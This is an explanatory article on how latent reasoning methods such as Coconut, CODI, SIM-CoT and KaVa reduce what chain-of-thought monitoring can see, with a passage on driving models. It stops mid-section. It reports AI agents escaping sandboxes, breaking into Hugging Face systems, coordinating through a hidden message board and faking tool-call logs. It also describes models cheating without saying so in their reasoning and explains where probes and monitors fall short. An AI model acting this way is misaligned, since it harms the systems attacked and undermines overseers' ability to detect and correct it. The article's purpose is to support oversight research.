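# What oversight loses when written reasoning is distilled into hidden representations

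## What written reasoning lets an overseer do

Large language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. This raises accuracy on arithmetic and other multi-step problems, and it lets a person or a program read the steps before the model acts. But writing is slow because the model has to run once for every word or piece of a word. Some developers therefore train models to write only the answer and carry the intermediate steps in hidden states, the vectors of numbers a model computes with. This is called latent reasoning. Coconut and CODI are two well-known methods for language models, and some driving models now work in a similar way. The training is often a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce what a teacher model achieves. How much oversight is lost depends on what overseers could use the written steps for.

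### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and one trip through the stack is called a forward pass. Each layer adjusts each vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has 28 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 3,584 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

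Within a pass, information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. Layer 20 can use what layer 19 computed, but layer 5 cannot use what layer 20 computed, either at the same position or at any later one. Written tokens get around this limit. The model chooses a token after the last layer and feeds it back in at the first, so the next pass can start from a result that took all 28 layers to compute. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its case for reading CoTs on this fact, because any chain of reasoning with more steps than the model has layers must go through the text at some point.

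The claim has a mathematical version. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, answering without written steps, can solve only a small class of problems, roughly those that a shallow circuit of simple logic gates can solve. With T written steps, it can solve anything that a circuit of T gates can. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds little to what a transformer can solve, while one that grows in proportion to the input's length adds much more.

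*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-32B on the GSM8K grade-school math word problems, once with room to write out the steps and once with a 32-token cap and an instruction to answer directly.

| Calculation steps in the problem | Problems | Correct, answering directly | Correct, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
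| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row covers only 14 problems, so its exact figures mean little, but the drop is already clear in the row above. Kurtulush also concedes that the experiment cannot separate the benefit of writing from the benefit of computing for longer. This matters a great deal for latent reasoning, because if the benefit comes from the extra passes, writing text is only one way to get them.

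### One problem, solved twice

A school buys 14 boxes of 6 pens, hands out 39 pens and divides the rest equally among 5 classrooms. How many does each classroom get? A model that reasons in writing might produce "14 × 6 = 84, 84 − 39 = 45, 45 ÷ 5 = 9" and then answer 9.

A latent-reasoning model feeds the hidden state from its last layer back into its first layer as the next input, without converting it into words. A vector used this way is called a latent token. The model might produce three latent tokens, then switch back to writing and print 9. It can still compute serially because the result of each pass feeds into the next. The overseer has three long lists of numbers and a 9, with no guarantee that the lists stand for 84, 45 and 9 in that order, or for any step a person would recognise.

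Suppose the model misreads 39 as 34. The written version contains "84 − 34 = 50", so a reader can quickly find the error. The latent version prints only 10, and the reader has to solve the problem independently to learn that the answer is wrong. It is worse if the model gets the right answer for a bad reason. A model that found the answer key in a file it had no permission to open may well mention the file in its CoT. Without the CoT, it prints 9, just as it would if it had solved the problem honestly.

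### Monitors, probes and a way to score them

A monitor is a person, program or model that inspects another model's text, actions or activations (its hidden states and other internal values) for signs of a specified behaviour. Today the monitor is often a second language model that reads the first model's CoT and flags anything suspicious.

A probe is a much simpler monitor that works on hidden states. Its builder collects hidden states from many runs, labels each run for some property, and trains a small classifier to predict the label. The classifier usually takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, using learned weights, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 200 security analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to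 tell whether each analysis contained a given step, such as tracing how data flows through the code. They fed each analysis back through the model and gave the probes the average of the hidden states over the first 256 reasoning tokens.

The usual measure for such a detector is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three runs in which a model cheated, and 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four honest runs. The cheating run has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one cheating and one honest run (0.7 and 0.4 are both below 0.8), so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

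Li and colleagues' probes of hidden states scored between 0.84 and 0.98, but simple classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. The hidden states came from a model that had just read the analysis, so the probes may have picked up nothing beyond what was in the text. A probe's score means little without a text-only baseline.

AUROC also doesn't account for how rare the behaviour is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 10 runs in 10,000 involve cheating, the detector catches 9 of them and raises about 500 false alarms.

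### What people use the text for

Most obviously, written reasoning lets an overseer catch an intention before the model acts on it. Korbak and colleagues collect cases in which models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors across 24 environments. In almost every one, monitors with access to the CoT did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and final outputs. The models tested were OpenAI's own, of undisclosed size, and three from other developers, including an open DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. OpenAI's CoT monitor was not running, but the company's own report, quoted in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), concludes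 that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

Activations also have the best chance of replacing text here, provided the overseer knows which intention to look for. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, with a model-based reviewer above them. Experience with such probes is narrow so far. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that two systems described in early 2026 target misuse by users and do not address a model that might learn to evade the probe.

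Checking an answer against its steps is harder without text. A probe can indicate that a model traced the data flow, but an overseer needs the actual steps to find out whether the tracing was right. Someone competent also has to read them. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the DeepSeek model's reasoning, its final answer and the reference answer. The jury scored 0.42 on exact agreement with human labels, while always answering "correct" would have scored 0.53. In one case, two human reviewers rejected an explanation of a memory error that could not occur, but the jury unanimously accepted it.

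Written reasoning also lets an overseer catch behaviour that nobody thought to look for. This is its clearest advantage over a probe, which needs labelled examples of a behaviour someone has already identified. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to be isolated from one another, but one of them wrote in its CoT, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A developer is unlikely to have trained a probe for that in advance, but any attentive reader would notice the sentence. Korbak and colleagues mention more ordinary discoveries of this kind, such as bugs in a test environment that people found by reading the traces.

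Written reasoning helps investigators work out why agents acted as they did after an incident. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI working with more than a thousand transcripts. They established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The main motive seemed to be learning how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, more than stealing answers. That motive would have been much harder to establish from a log of actions alone, although the agents' messages to one another would have helped, and those would survive a switch to latent reasoning. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had succeeded in faking some of the recorded tool calls, but they showed no apparent interest in doctoring their chains of thought.

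The investigators could not query the main model involved, as Henry notes, but they could still read the transcripts. Saved hidden states would be much less useful in that position, because decoding a latent token generally requires the model that produced it, or tools built while that model was still available. Storage is not the obstacle, since a latent token takes up about 10 kilobytes for a model the size of Qwen-2.5-32B.

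Outsiders are always in that position. Li and colleagues rank what an observer may see in four tiers: internal activations, the raw trace, a processed summary of it, and the explanation shown to users. Only the developer, or someone with a copy of the weights, can see the activations. Researchers, auditors and customers of a commercial model depend on text, and often on a summary of the trace. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the evaluation group where Wijk and Cotra work, wants outside investigators to have complete transcripts and to be able to run the models themselves. If a model reasoned in hidden states, investigators with only a transcript would see just the prompts, actions and answers.

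### Why an unfaithful trace can still be useful

A common objection is that CoTs do not accurately describe how a model reached its answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports a test in which researchers added hints to problems and examined the cases where the model used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were unfaithful, meaning they did not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

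Monitorability, as distinct from faithfulness, is how reliably a monitor can detect a specified behaviour from what it can see. A trace can omit half the causes of a decision and still reveal the decision. If an agent writes "edit the test file so that it always passes", the monitor has enough evidence to detect the cheating, even if the trace doesn't explain why the agent preferred it to fixing the code. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) suggests treating the CoT as a scratchpad the model works on rather than as a narrative. On that view, a long plan tends to leave evidence in the trace because the model needs the scratchpad to carry it out. A trace can also be perfectly faithful but useless to a monitor that cannot follow its technical argument.

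Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of the scratchpad argument in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, including one with eight billion parameters. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without written reasoning. Then they removed one fact from the prompt and measured how much less often the model gave that answer. For example, if a model reaches the right diagnosis in 50% of attempts when the prompt includes the patient's sex and in 40% when it does not, then at least a fifth of the right answers, (50 − 40)/50, were influenced by that fact. On a hard diagnosis task, the measured share was at least 19% for sex and at least 24% for one clinical attribute. The CoTs almost never mentioned either influence.

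Their explanation is that a model may need a CoT to reach its answer, but not to produce the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch. For example, the model may need to write to convert laboratory values, then let the patient's sex influence the diagnosis within a single pass. They expect monitoring to become reliable when the behaviour requires many consecutive passes. Reading the CoT is therefore a poor way to detect small biases, but probably a much better way to detect elaborate schemes. Cheating can also be hard to detect this way. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models that cheated on its tests often did not reason about it in their CoT.

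### The 2025 warning

Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from the main AI companies, universities and safety organisations, published a position paper in July 2025. They give two reasons why chains of thought may be monitorable. On hard tasks, a transformer has to use the text as working memory, and by default people can read that text. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to write out its reasoning, which helps oversight but can't be relied on. They claim only that some of the reasoning must appear in the text. The incriminating part might not appear, and some dangerous acts may need little reasoning.

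They call the opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers currently train models. More reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results however it gets them, could make the text drift from readable English. Training a model to produce CoTs that are shorter or look safer could weaken their connection to what the model does. Training aimed at the final answers could also change the reasoning. All of these would degrade the text gradually, and a developer who kept measuring it might notice in time.

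Latent reasoning, the remaining item on Korbak and colleagues' list, differs from the others because it gives the model a second route from its top layer back to its bottom layer. Their argument from necessity holds only while the written token is the only such route. They write that models built this way might not need to put any of their thoughts into words, and that overseers would see less of the reasoning even if nothing in training pushed the model to hide it. They ask for research on hybrids that keep part of the reasoning in text, but they don't ask developers to avoid latent reasoning designs. They suggest that developers weigh the loss before adopting an architecture without a monitorable CoT, and record the decision in the model's published documentation if they deploy it.

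In 2025, it was an open question whether a developer could make up for the loss of written reasoning by reading a model's activations. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) asked 25 experts from companies, government and academia about this as part of a wider study for UK AISI. The paper concluded that methods for examining a model's internals were promising as a backstop but not yet mature enough to compensate for what oversight could lose elsewhere.

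## How language models are trained to reason without writing

To train a model to reason in writing, developers give it questions with worked solutions and adjust its parameters until it assigns a high probability to each token of the solution. They do this by minimizing the loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Latent reasoning has no such target, because nobody can look up the correct hidden state for a step. Each training method uses a substitute target, which determines which parts of the written solution the model is trained to keep.

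### The first attempts

In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) used a teacher model that writes out its reasoning steps to train a student that answers without writing them. As the teacher writes, its hidden states form a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each written token. The researchers took one vector per layer along the diagonal, from the bottom layer at the first token to the top layer at the last, and trained the student to answer from those vectors. They then trained another network, the emulator, to predict the vectors from the question alone, minimising the squared distance between its predictions and the teacher's states. Finally, they joined the emulator to the student and trained the pair on answers only, without written steps. They note that the pair's reasoning may diverge from the teacher's during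 this phase.

Matching vectors also caused a problem when a solution could be written in more than one way. If someone owns 30 history books and 25 literature books, a solution can begin with 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, and the teacher's hidden states differ between the two. The prediction with the smallest average squared error lies halfway between them and represents neither. The fix was to let the emulator produce several candidate vectors, each tied to a particular written token.

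A year later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, dropped the teacher and deleted the text a little at a time, a method they call stepwise internalisation. For 12 × 34, the written solution contains the partial products 48 and 360, with their digits reversed to make them easier to predict: 8 4 + 0 6 3. The model first learns to write all of this and then the answer. The next stage removes the 8, the one after it removes the 4, and after six removals the model has to go straight from the question to the answer. With s tokens removed from a solution z of m tokens, the loss is:

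−log P(answer, zₛ₊₁ … zₘ | question)

Each removal changed the loss abruptly, which made training unstable. So the researchers reset the optimiser, the part of the training software that keeps running averages of past adjustments, whenever they removed a token. About 2% of the time they also removed more tokens than scheduled, to make the transition to the next stage smoother. Their models ranged from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Mistral 7B, with seven billion.

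A model trained this way has no latent tokens. It reasons in its ordinary layers while it processes the question and the answer, so an overseer can examine hidden states only at the question and answer tokens. By the last stage of training, the loss depends only on the answer.

### Coconut

Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, keeps the gradual removal but puts latent tokens where the text used to be. The model first learns to write full solutions. At stage k, the developer replaces the first k steps with k × c latent tokens, where c is a fixed number, and places a marker before and after them. If the solution has M steps, written s₁ to s_M, and Z stands for the latent tokens, the loss at stage k is:

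−log P(sₖ₊₁ … s_M, answer | question, Z)

In one problem from the CODI paper, for example, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday and 6 times as many on Tuesday, and his total for Monday to Wednesday is 41 miles. The task is to find how far he walked on Wednesday. The reference solution has three steps, and Hao and colleagues set c to 2 for problems of this type.

| Stage | What the model sees or produces after the question |
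|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 6 = 24, 4 + 24 = 28, 41 − 28 = 13, answer 13 |
| 1 | 2 latent tokens, 4 + 24 = 28, 41 − 28 = 13, answer 13 |
| 2 | 4 latent tokens, 41 − 28 = 13, answer 13 |
| 3 | 6 latent tokens, answer 13 |

One more stage keeps the six latent tokens and deletes whatever text remains in solutions longer than three steps.

At stage 1, the latent tokens lower the loss if they make "4 + 24 = 28" easier to predict. Storing the number 24 helps with that, but storing the fact that it came from multiplying 4 by 6 does not. The latent tokens also don't need to store the question, because the model can still attend to it. At stage 2, the useful number is 28. At stage 3, the loss depends only on predicting 13, so a latent token that already contained 13 would work as well as one that contained 28. Hao and colleagues explicitly state that the objective trains the latent tokens to help predict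 the text that comes after the deleted text, not to compress what was deleted. They consider this an advantage, since the model may find a better representation than language.

The stages are necessary. When Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 directly on the final stage, it did no better than the no-CoT baseline, a model trained to answer without writing out its reasoning. Coconut is also slow to train because each latent token depends on the one before it, so an example with six latent tokens takes seven sequential forward passes.

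In use, the model produces a fixed number of latent tokens whether the problem is easy or hard. Hao and colleagues also tried a small classifier that decides when to stop. It worked about equally well, but they chose the fixed length because it was simpler. An overseer therefore loses even the crude signal of an unusually long written trace.

### CODI

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, avoid the stages by having one model do two tasks at once. As teacher, it learns to write the solution and the answer. As student, it produces six latent tokens and then the answer. A third loss pulls the two together at a single point, the colon in "The answer is:". The total is a weighted sum:

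L = α · L(teacher) + β · L(student) + γ · L(align)

The teacher and student losses are ordinary prediction losses, with Q for the question and Z for the latent tokens:

L(teacher) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, Q), where y is the written solution followed by the answer

L(student) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, Q, Z), where y is the answer only

The alignment loss compares the hidden state h at the colon, layer by layer, across all M layers:

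L(align) = (1/M) Σₗ | hₗ(teacher) − hₗ(student) |

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors. Shen and colleagues divide the differences by the spread of the teacher's values, because some layers have much larger values than others. They also block this loss from adjusting the teacher's side. They set α and β to 1, and γ to 1 for GPT-2 and to 20 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

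The colon is a sensible place to compare hidden states because the model is about to produce the answer there and can attend to everything before it. Shen and colleagues argue that the written solution shifts the hidden state at the colon by an amount that depends on the solution, and that the student can learn to reproduce this shift. Their derivation leaves out the softmax, which makes attention weights add up to one. With the softmax included, attention to the solution would also reduce attention to the question, so treating the solution's effect as an added shift is only an approximation.

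For Walt's problem, the teacher's text would be "4 × 6 = 24, 4 + 24 = 28", then "The answer is: 13". Shen and colleagues omit the last step, 41 − 28 = 13, because the teacher could otherwise copy 13 from the text, and its state at the colon would contain little of the reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply when they included the step.

They then examined how a trained model handles this problem, using the logit lens to find the vocabulary words closest to each hidden state. At the marker that opens the latent phase, the closest word was 24. The six latent tokens after it alternated between punctuation and 28, and the model answered 13. 24 and 28 are the correct intermediate results, in the correct order. The readout contains no multiplication sign and does not show that 24 is a number of miles walked on Tuesday.

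CODI's losses favour the parts of the written solution that change the teacher's state just before the answer, and they set no target for individual latent tokens. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) found a matching difference in the vectors, with latent tokens well separated in Coconut and more diffuse in CODI.

The same weights in a CODI model also learn to write solutions, so an overseer could ask the model to write out its reasoning. However, the model would write this in a separate run, and it can write good solutions without using that ability in its latent reasoning. Shen and colleagues' model did this when trained without the alignment loss.

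### SIM-CoT

Training can fail when there is no target for each latent token. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Coconut on GPT-2 with increasing numbers of latent tokens, and accuracy collapsed in a run with five. The average distance between latent tokens in that run was 4.2, compared with 28.3 in a successful run. The logit lens showed mostly numbers, and nearly all the operators were missing. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) also observed latent tokens collapsing onto a narrow set of words.

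SIM-CoT adds a decoder, a second language model with the same architecture, which has to write step k when given only latent token k. If yₖ,ₜ is token t of step k and zₖ is the latent token, the added loss is:

L(step) = −Σₖ Σₜ log P(yₖ,ₜ | zₖ, yₖ,₁ … yₖ,ₜ₋₁)

Because the decoder can't see the question, the first latent token for Walt's problem has to contain enough information for the decoder to write "4 × 6 = 24". The errors flow back through the decoder into the latent token and then into the main model. A developer can add this loss to Coconut or CODI, as Wei and colleagues did with models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B.

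Of the four latent-token methods, only this one directly scores how well each latent token preserves the wording of its step. It still does not force the latent token to encode everything in the step, because the decoder sees the step's correct earlier tokens during training. After "4 × 6 =", for example, a competent decoder can work out 24 by itself, so the latent token mainly has to supply which numbers and operator to use.

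Developers discard the decoder after training because the model doesn't need it to answer. A reviewer of a SIM-CoT model should ask for it because it was trained to translate the model's hidden reasoning into text, even though its usefulness for monitoring still has to be tested.

### KaVa

KaVa uses a different part of the teacher's internals, the key-value cache. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which fetch information from earlier positions. For every token, each head computes two vectors, a key and a value. At later positions, the head scores the earlier keys and takes a mix of the values weighted by those scores. The cache stores the keys and values so that the software doesn't have to recompute them.

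Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues (2025), in *KaVa*, train the student's cache to match the teacher's. The teacher's cache has an entry for every token of the written solution, while the student has 24 latent tokens, so the developers must first shorten the teacher's cache to 24 entries. They score each entry separately in every head of every layer:

score = λ · importance + (1 − λ) · diversity

Importance is the average attention that the answer's tokens pay to the entry. Diversity is higher for keys that differ from the rest. With λ set to 0.1, diversity gets most of the weight. The new loss compares the 24 surviving keys K and values V with the student's:

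L(cache) = (1/48) · ( ‖K(teacher) − K(student)‖ᵖ + ‖V(teacher) − V(student)‖ᵖ )

Here p is 1 for absolute differences and 2 for squared ones, and 48 is twice the number of latent tokens. The full objective adds this term to CODI's three losses. The student also computes all 24 latent tokens together and refines them over three passes, so it gets far fewer serial steps than it would by computing them one at a time.

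Each head selects entries separately, so the target for one latent token may combine the key of "discount" in one head with the key of "650" in another. The effect is visible when solutions are long. Kuzina and colleagues, whose models have 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, give the example of a problem about two $650 televisions with 25% off. The latent tokens read almost exactly as 650 × 2 = 1300 after training on bare equations, but mostly as dollar signs after training on prose solutions, although the answer was correct both times. Kuzina and colleagues suspect that the selection step causes this difference. An equation-only solution averages about 20 tokens, so it usually fits into the 24 slots, while a prose solution is too long and some of its entries are dropped.

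### Telling the methods apart

A developer's documentation may say only that a model "reasons in latent space". The training code is more informative.

| Method | What to look for in the training code | What the loss scores at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled hidden states (2023) | A separate emulator network | The answer |
| Stepwise internalisation | A schedule that deletes tokens and puts nothing in their place | The answer |
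| Coconut | A schedule that swaps written steps for latent tokens | The answer |
| CODI | Two runs per example, compared at one token | The answer, the state before it, and the teacher's written solution |
| SIM-CoT | A decoder that is missing from the finished model | The answer and each written step, plus CODI's other losses if it builds on CODI |
| KaVa | A routine that shortens the teacher's cache | As for CODI, plus the shortened cache |

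The methods published in 2026 mostly vary these targets. *LoRi* (Solgi, Tian and Zhang, 2026) matches the teacher's and student's hidden states only along a small number of shared directions, which should capture what solutions have in common better than an unusual remark in one of them. *A\*-Thought-V2* (2026), tested with a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, trains each latent token towards a blended distribution over the words of the compressed step. This distribution can record the words but not their order. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) trains a block of latent tokens to predict the text of its step together, through either the model's own output layer or a decoder like SIM-CoT's.

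### What the choice of loss does to the latent tokens

In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on the same data with several different losses. They then froze each trained model and trained a new decoder to reconstruct the written steps from its latent tokens. A better reconstruction meant that the tokens had retained more of the steps.

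Latent tokens trained only on the answer contained little that the decoder could use, and the model was no more accurate than the no-CoT baseline. Chen and colleagues traced this to the training signal, which was concentrated on the first latent token and gave the later ones hardly any guidance. Coconut-style staged training preserved much more of the reasoning steps, and combining it with a SIM-CoT-style decoder preserved the most. The decoder loss did not help without the stages. In every model, reconstruction got worse towards the end of the chain.

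One of the losses, which pulled each latent token towards the average of the word vectors in its step, lowered both accuracy and reconstruction compared with using stages alone. A latent token can be close to that average and still have lost the details of the step.

Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on how much of the reasoning survives in the latent tokens. Their evidence is a correlation across a handful of training methods on one very small model. If the result held generally, it would help oversight, because developers who wanted capable models would preserve the reasoning anyway. But the test measures how well the reference steps can be recovered, and an overseer often needs to know something that no reference solution contains.

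### What a right answer does not protect

Suppose the person asking about Walt adds, "I think it's 27." In a written solution, the model might write, "The user suggests 27. That would be right if Tuesday were 6 miles more than Monday, but the question says 6 times as many, so 24," and then continue to 13. An overseer reading this learns that the prompt contained a misleading cue, that the model noticed it, and why the model rejected it.

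Suppose one set of latent tokens preserves the remark about 27 and another contains only 24 and 28, but both make 13 equally likely. A loss on the answer depends on the latent tokens only through the probability of the answer, so it is the same for both sets, and training does not favor the first.

The other objectives protect the remark to different degrees. In Coconut, the remark matters while it is still part of the remaining text, because earlier latent tokens must help predict it. Once the schedule deletes it, it matters only if later steps depend on it. In CODI, it matters as far as it changes the teacher's state at the colon, where the model is about to write 13 and hardly needs 27. KaVa favors diverse entries, so it might keep an odd remark even if the answer's tokens do not attend to it, though in scattered pieces. SIM-CoT would score the remark word for word if the training solution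 contained it.

The main difficulty is that the solutions in these datasets are correct derivations, mostly written by GPT-4 for school mathematics. They contain no motives such as "I'll agree with the user to please them", because they aren't records of a model misbehaving. A SIM-CoT decoder trained on them is trained only to produce correct arithmetic. If the model followed the cue and answered 27, the decoder would not have been trained to report it.

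The information may still be there. Training does not push the model to erase the remark either, and the latent tokens have plenty of room for it. A GPT-2 text token is one of 50,257, so it can carry at most 15.6 bits, and a 20-token solution can carry at most about 312. A GPT-2 latent token has 768 numbers. Even if each number carried only one reliable bit, six latent tokens could hold more than 4,600 bits. Chen and colleagues make a general version of this comparison and warn that the extra room may also fill with noise and spurious correlations.

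Latent tokens can preserve useful alternatives even when no loss term trains the model to keep them. Hao and colleagues tested a GPT-2 model on a logic task that requires finding a path through a network of invented categories. When they made the model switch to writing after one latent token, it spread its probability over several possible next steps, as if it were keeping them all open. After two latent tokens, the spread was narrower. The latent tokens may therefore contain alternatives while the model still needs them, but an overseer usually wants to know about options the model has already rejected.

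A cue that changes the answer must first affect some hidden state, but that state need not belong to a latent token. When the model produces its answer, it can attend directly to the question, including the words "I think it's 27", and bypass the latent tokens. Models that write out their reasoning can bypass it in the same way, which is how patient sex influenced diagnoses in Bürger and colleagues' experiments without appearing in the text. An overseer who inspects only the latent tokens can therefore miss the influence even if the tokens are translated perfectly.

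### Text that disappears before training starts

Much of the language is removed from the written reasoning before any of these methods is applied. Deng and colleagues created the standard training set, GSM8K-Aug, in 2023 by having GPT-4 generate several hundred thousand problems in the style of GSM8K. They trained their teacher model on only the equations in its solutions, to bring the number of steps closer to the number of layers. Most later work has used this equation-only format. According to Shen and colleagues, solutions average 49 tokens with prose and 20 without it.

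One of the equation-only examples in their paper shows how a solution without prose can leave out an assumption. In a company of 600 employees, 30% got a promotion and 10% got a bonus, and the problem is to find how many got neither. The solution reads "600 × 30/100 = 180, 600 × 10/100 = 60, 180 + 60 = 240, 600 − 240 = 360". Adding 180 and 60 assumes that nobody got both. If everyone with a bonus had also been promoted, the answer would be 420. A solution in prose might have stated the assumption, or at least said what the 240 stood for, and a reader could have objected.

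Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, use the equation-only format because keeping the prose lowers accuracy. They also train one-billion-parameter models on common-sense questions, using a dataset in which people explained why the right answer is right and why the others are wrong. Before training, they remove the explanations of the wrong answers and keep only the facts that support the right one. This matches the equation format and keeps the solutions short.

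Some studies use fuller text. Shen et al. and Kuzina et al. also train on the prose version, and Coconut's logic problems use full sentences, though only those on the successful path. But in most comparisons between written and latent reasoning, the model that reasons in writing produces only a line of equations, so it would not mention a user's hint either. A latent model that looks as easy to monitor as this baseline has only matched a model that writes very little. To find out what oversight would lose if a latent model were deployed, a reviewer needs to compare it with the model it would replace, with that model writing as freely as it does now.

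## How driving models replace written reasoning, and what remains to inspect

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and text and outputs actions. In a car, the output is usually a path for the next few seconds. Some driving VLAs first write a short explanation, such as "slow down because the car ahead is braking". Others reason in hidden states. Developers have a stronger motive to avoid written reasoning in driving than in school mathematics, because the car keeps moving while the model writes.

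### Why driving has a hard time limit

At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres a second. It can follow its previous plan while the model works on the next one, but the new plan will be based on earlier camera images and won't reflect changes since they were taken, such as a child stepping into the road.

*SlackDrive* (2026) builds this limit into its scoring. It tests budgets of 130, 180, 250 and 340 milliseconds per plan and gives any late plan a score of zero. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose models drove a real Toyota Corolla with no such cut-off. The median delay before a new motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. With Astra, the car had typically travelled about 4 metres since the latest camera image. Stopping the car while the model reasoned added a different delay, because the Corolla's steering only turned once the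 car was rolling. Most of a steering change took a median of 4.0 seconds from a standstill, compared with 1.9 seconds on the move.

A driving VLA that reasons in text first writes an explanation, one token at a time, then uses the explanation and the camera images to produce the path. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this process for two such models, Alpamayo-R1 and AutoVLA. Alpamayo-R1, from NVIDIA, writes a "chain of causation" that links what the cameras show to the manoeuvre the car is about to make.

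The delay from the first stage is easiest to see in models that can skip it. *CAR-VLA* (2026) reports a latency of 1.47 seconds without written reasoning and 3.47 seconds with 505 reasoning tokens, or about 4 milliseconds per extra token. An in-car computer can be much slower. *VERDI* (Feng, Mei and colleagues, 2025) cites a speed of 44.5 tokens per second for a four-billion-parameter model on an Orin X driving chip. At that speed, even a 70-token explanation takes 1.6 seconds.

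Three other papers allow similar comparisons. *STEER* (2026) trains a model to choose when to write. *TacitVLA* (2026) generates no text while driving. In *ColaVLA*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) timed their latent model against two models that reason in text, OmniDrive and SOLVE-VLM, on the same type of GPU.

| System | Time per plan with written reasoning | Time per plan with less or none |
|---|---|---|
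| CAR-VLA | 3.47 s | 1.47 s |
| STEER | 6.7 s | 5.1 s, writing only in some scenes |
| TacitVLA | 0.27 s | 0.13 s |
| ColaVLA | 3.7 s (OmniDrive and SOLVE-VLM) | 0.73 s |

These times are hard to compare between papers. Peng and colleagues measured OmniDrive at 3.7 seconds, but Feng and colleagues measured it at 0.55 seconds on a different GPU. Only one of the runs may have included the written reasoning. The format of the path also affects the time. According to *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026), AutoVLA took 9.31 seconds when it wrote the path as text and 3.95 seconds when it used special action tokens. A reviewer should therefore ask how much of a claimed speed-up came from dropping the reasoning.

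Dropping the written reasoning may not be enough to meet SlackDrive's budgets, either. TacitVLA would meet all four on the hardware its developers used, but ColaVLA would miss all of them.

### Designs that replace the text with other supervision

Language models lack a ready-made training target for latent tokens, but driving logs provide one because they record what happened next. Other vision models can supply more targets by labelling the images. Several driving designs therefore train their latent tokens to represent the scene and its future, without using written explanations.

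*Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) describes LCDrive, which tries out possible futures before choosing a path. It uses a small language model with half a billion parameters, which represents a 6.4-second path as 64 tokens, one per tenth of a second, each standing for one of 1,024 small movements.

To reason, LCDrive first proposes ten of these movements, which cover one second. It then predicts two world-model tokens, vectors that summarise where the nearest road users will be, relative to the car, during that second. It proposes the next second on that basis, and so on for five seconds. With A for a block of proposed movements and W for a predicted state of the world, one candidate future is:

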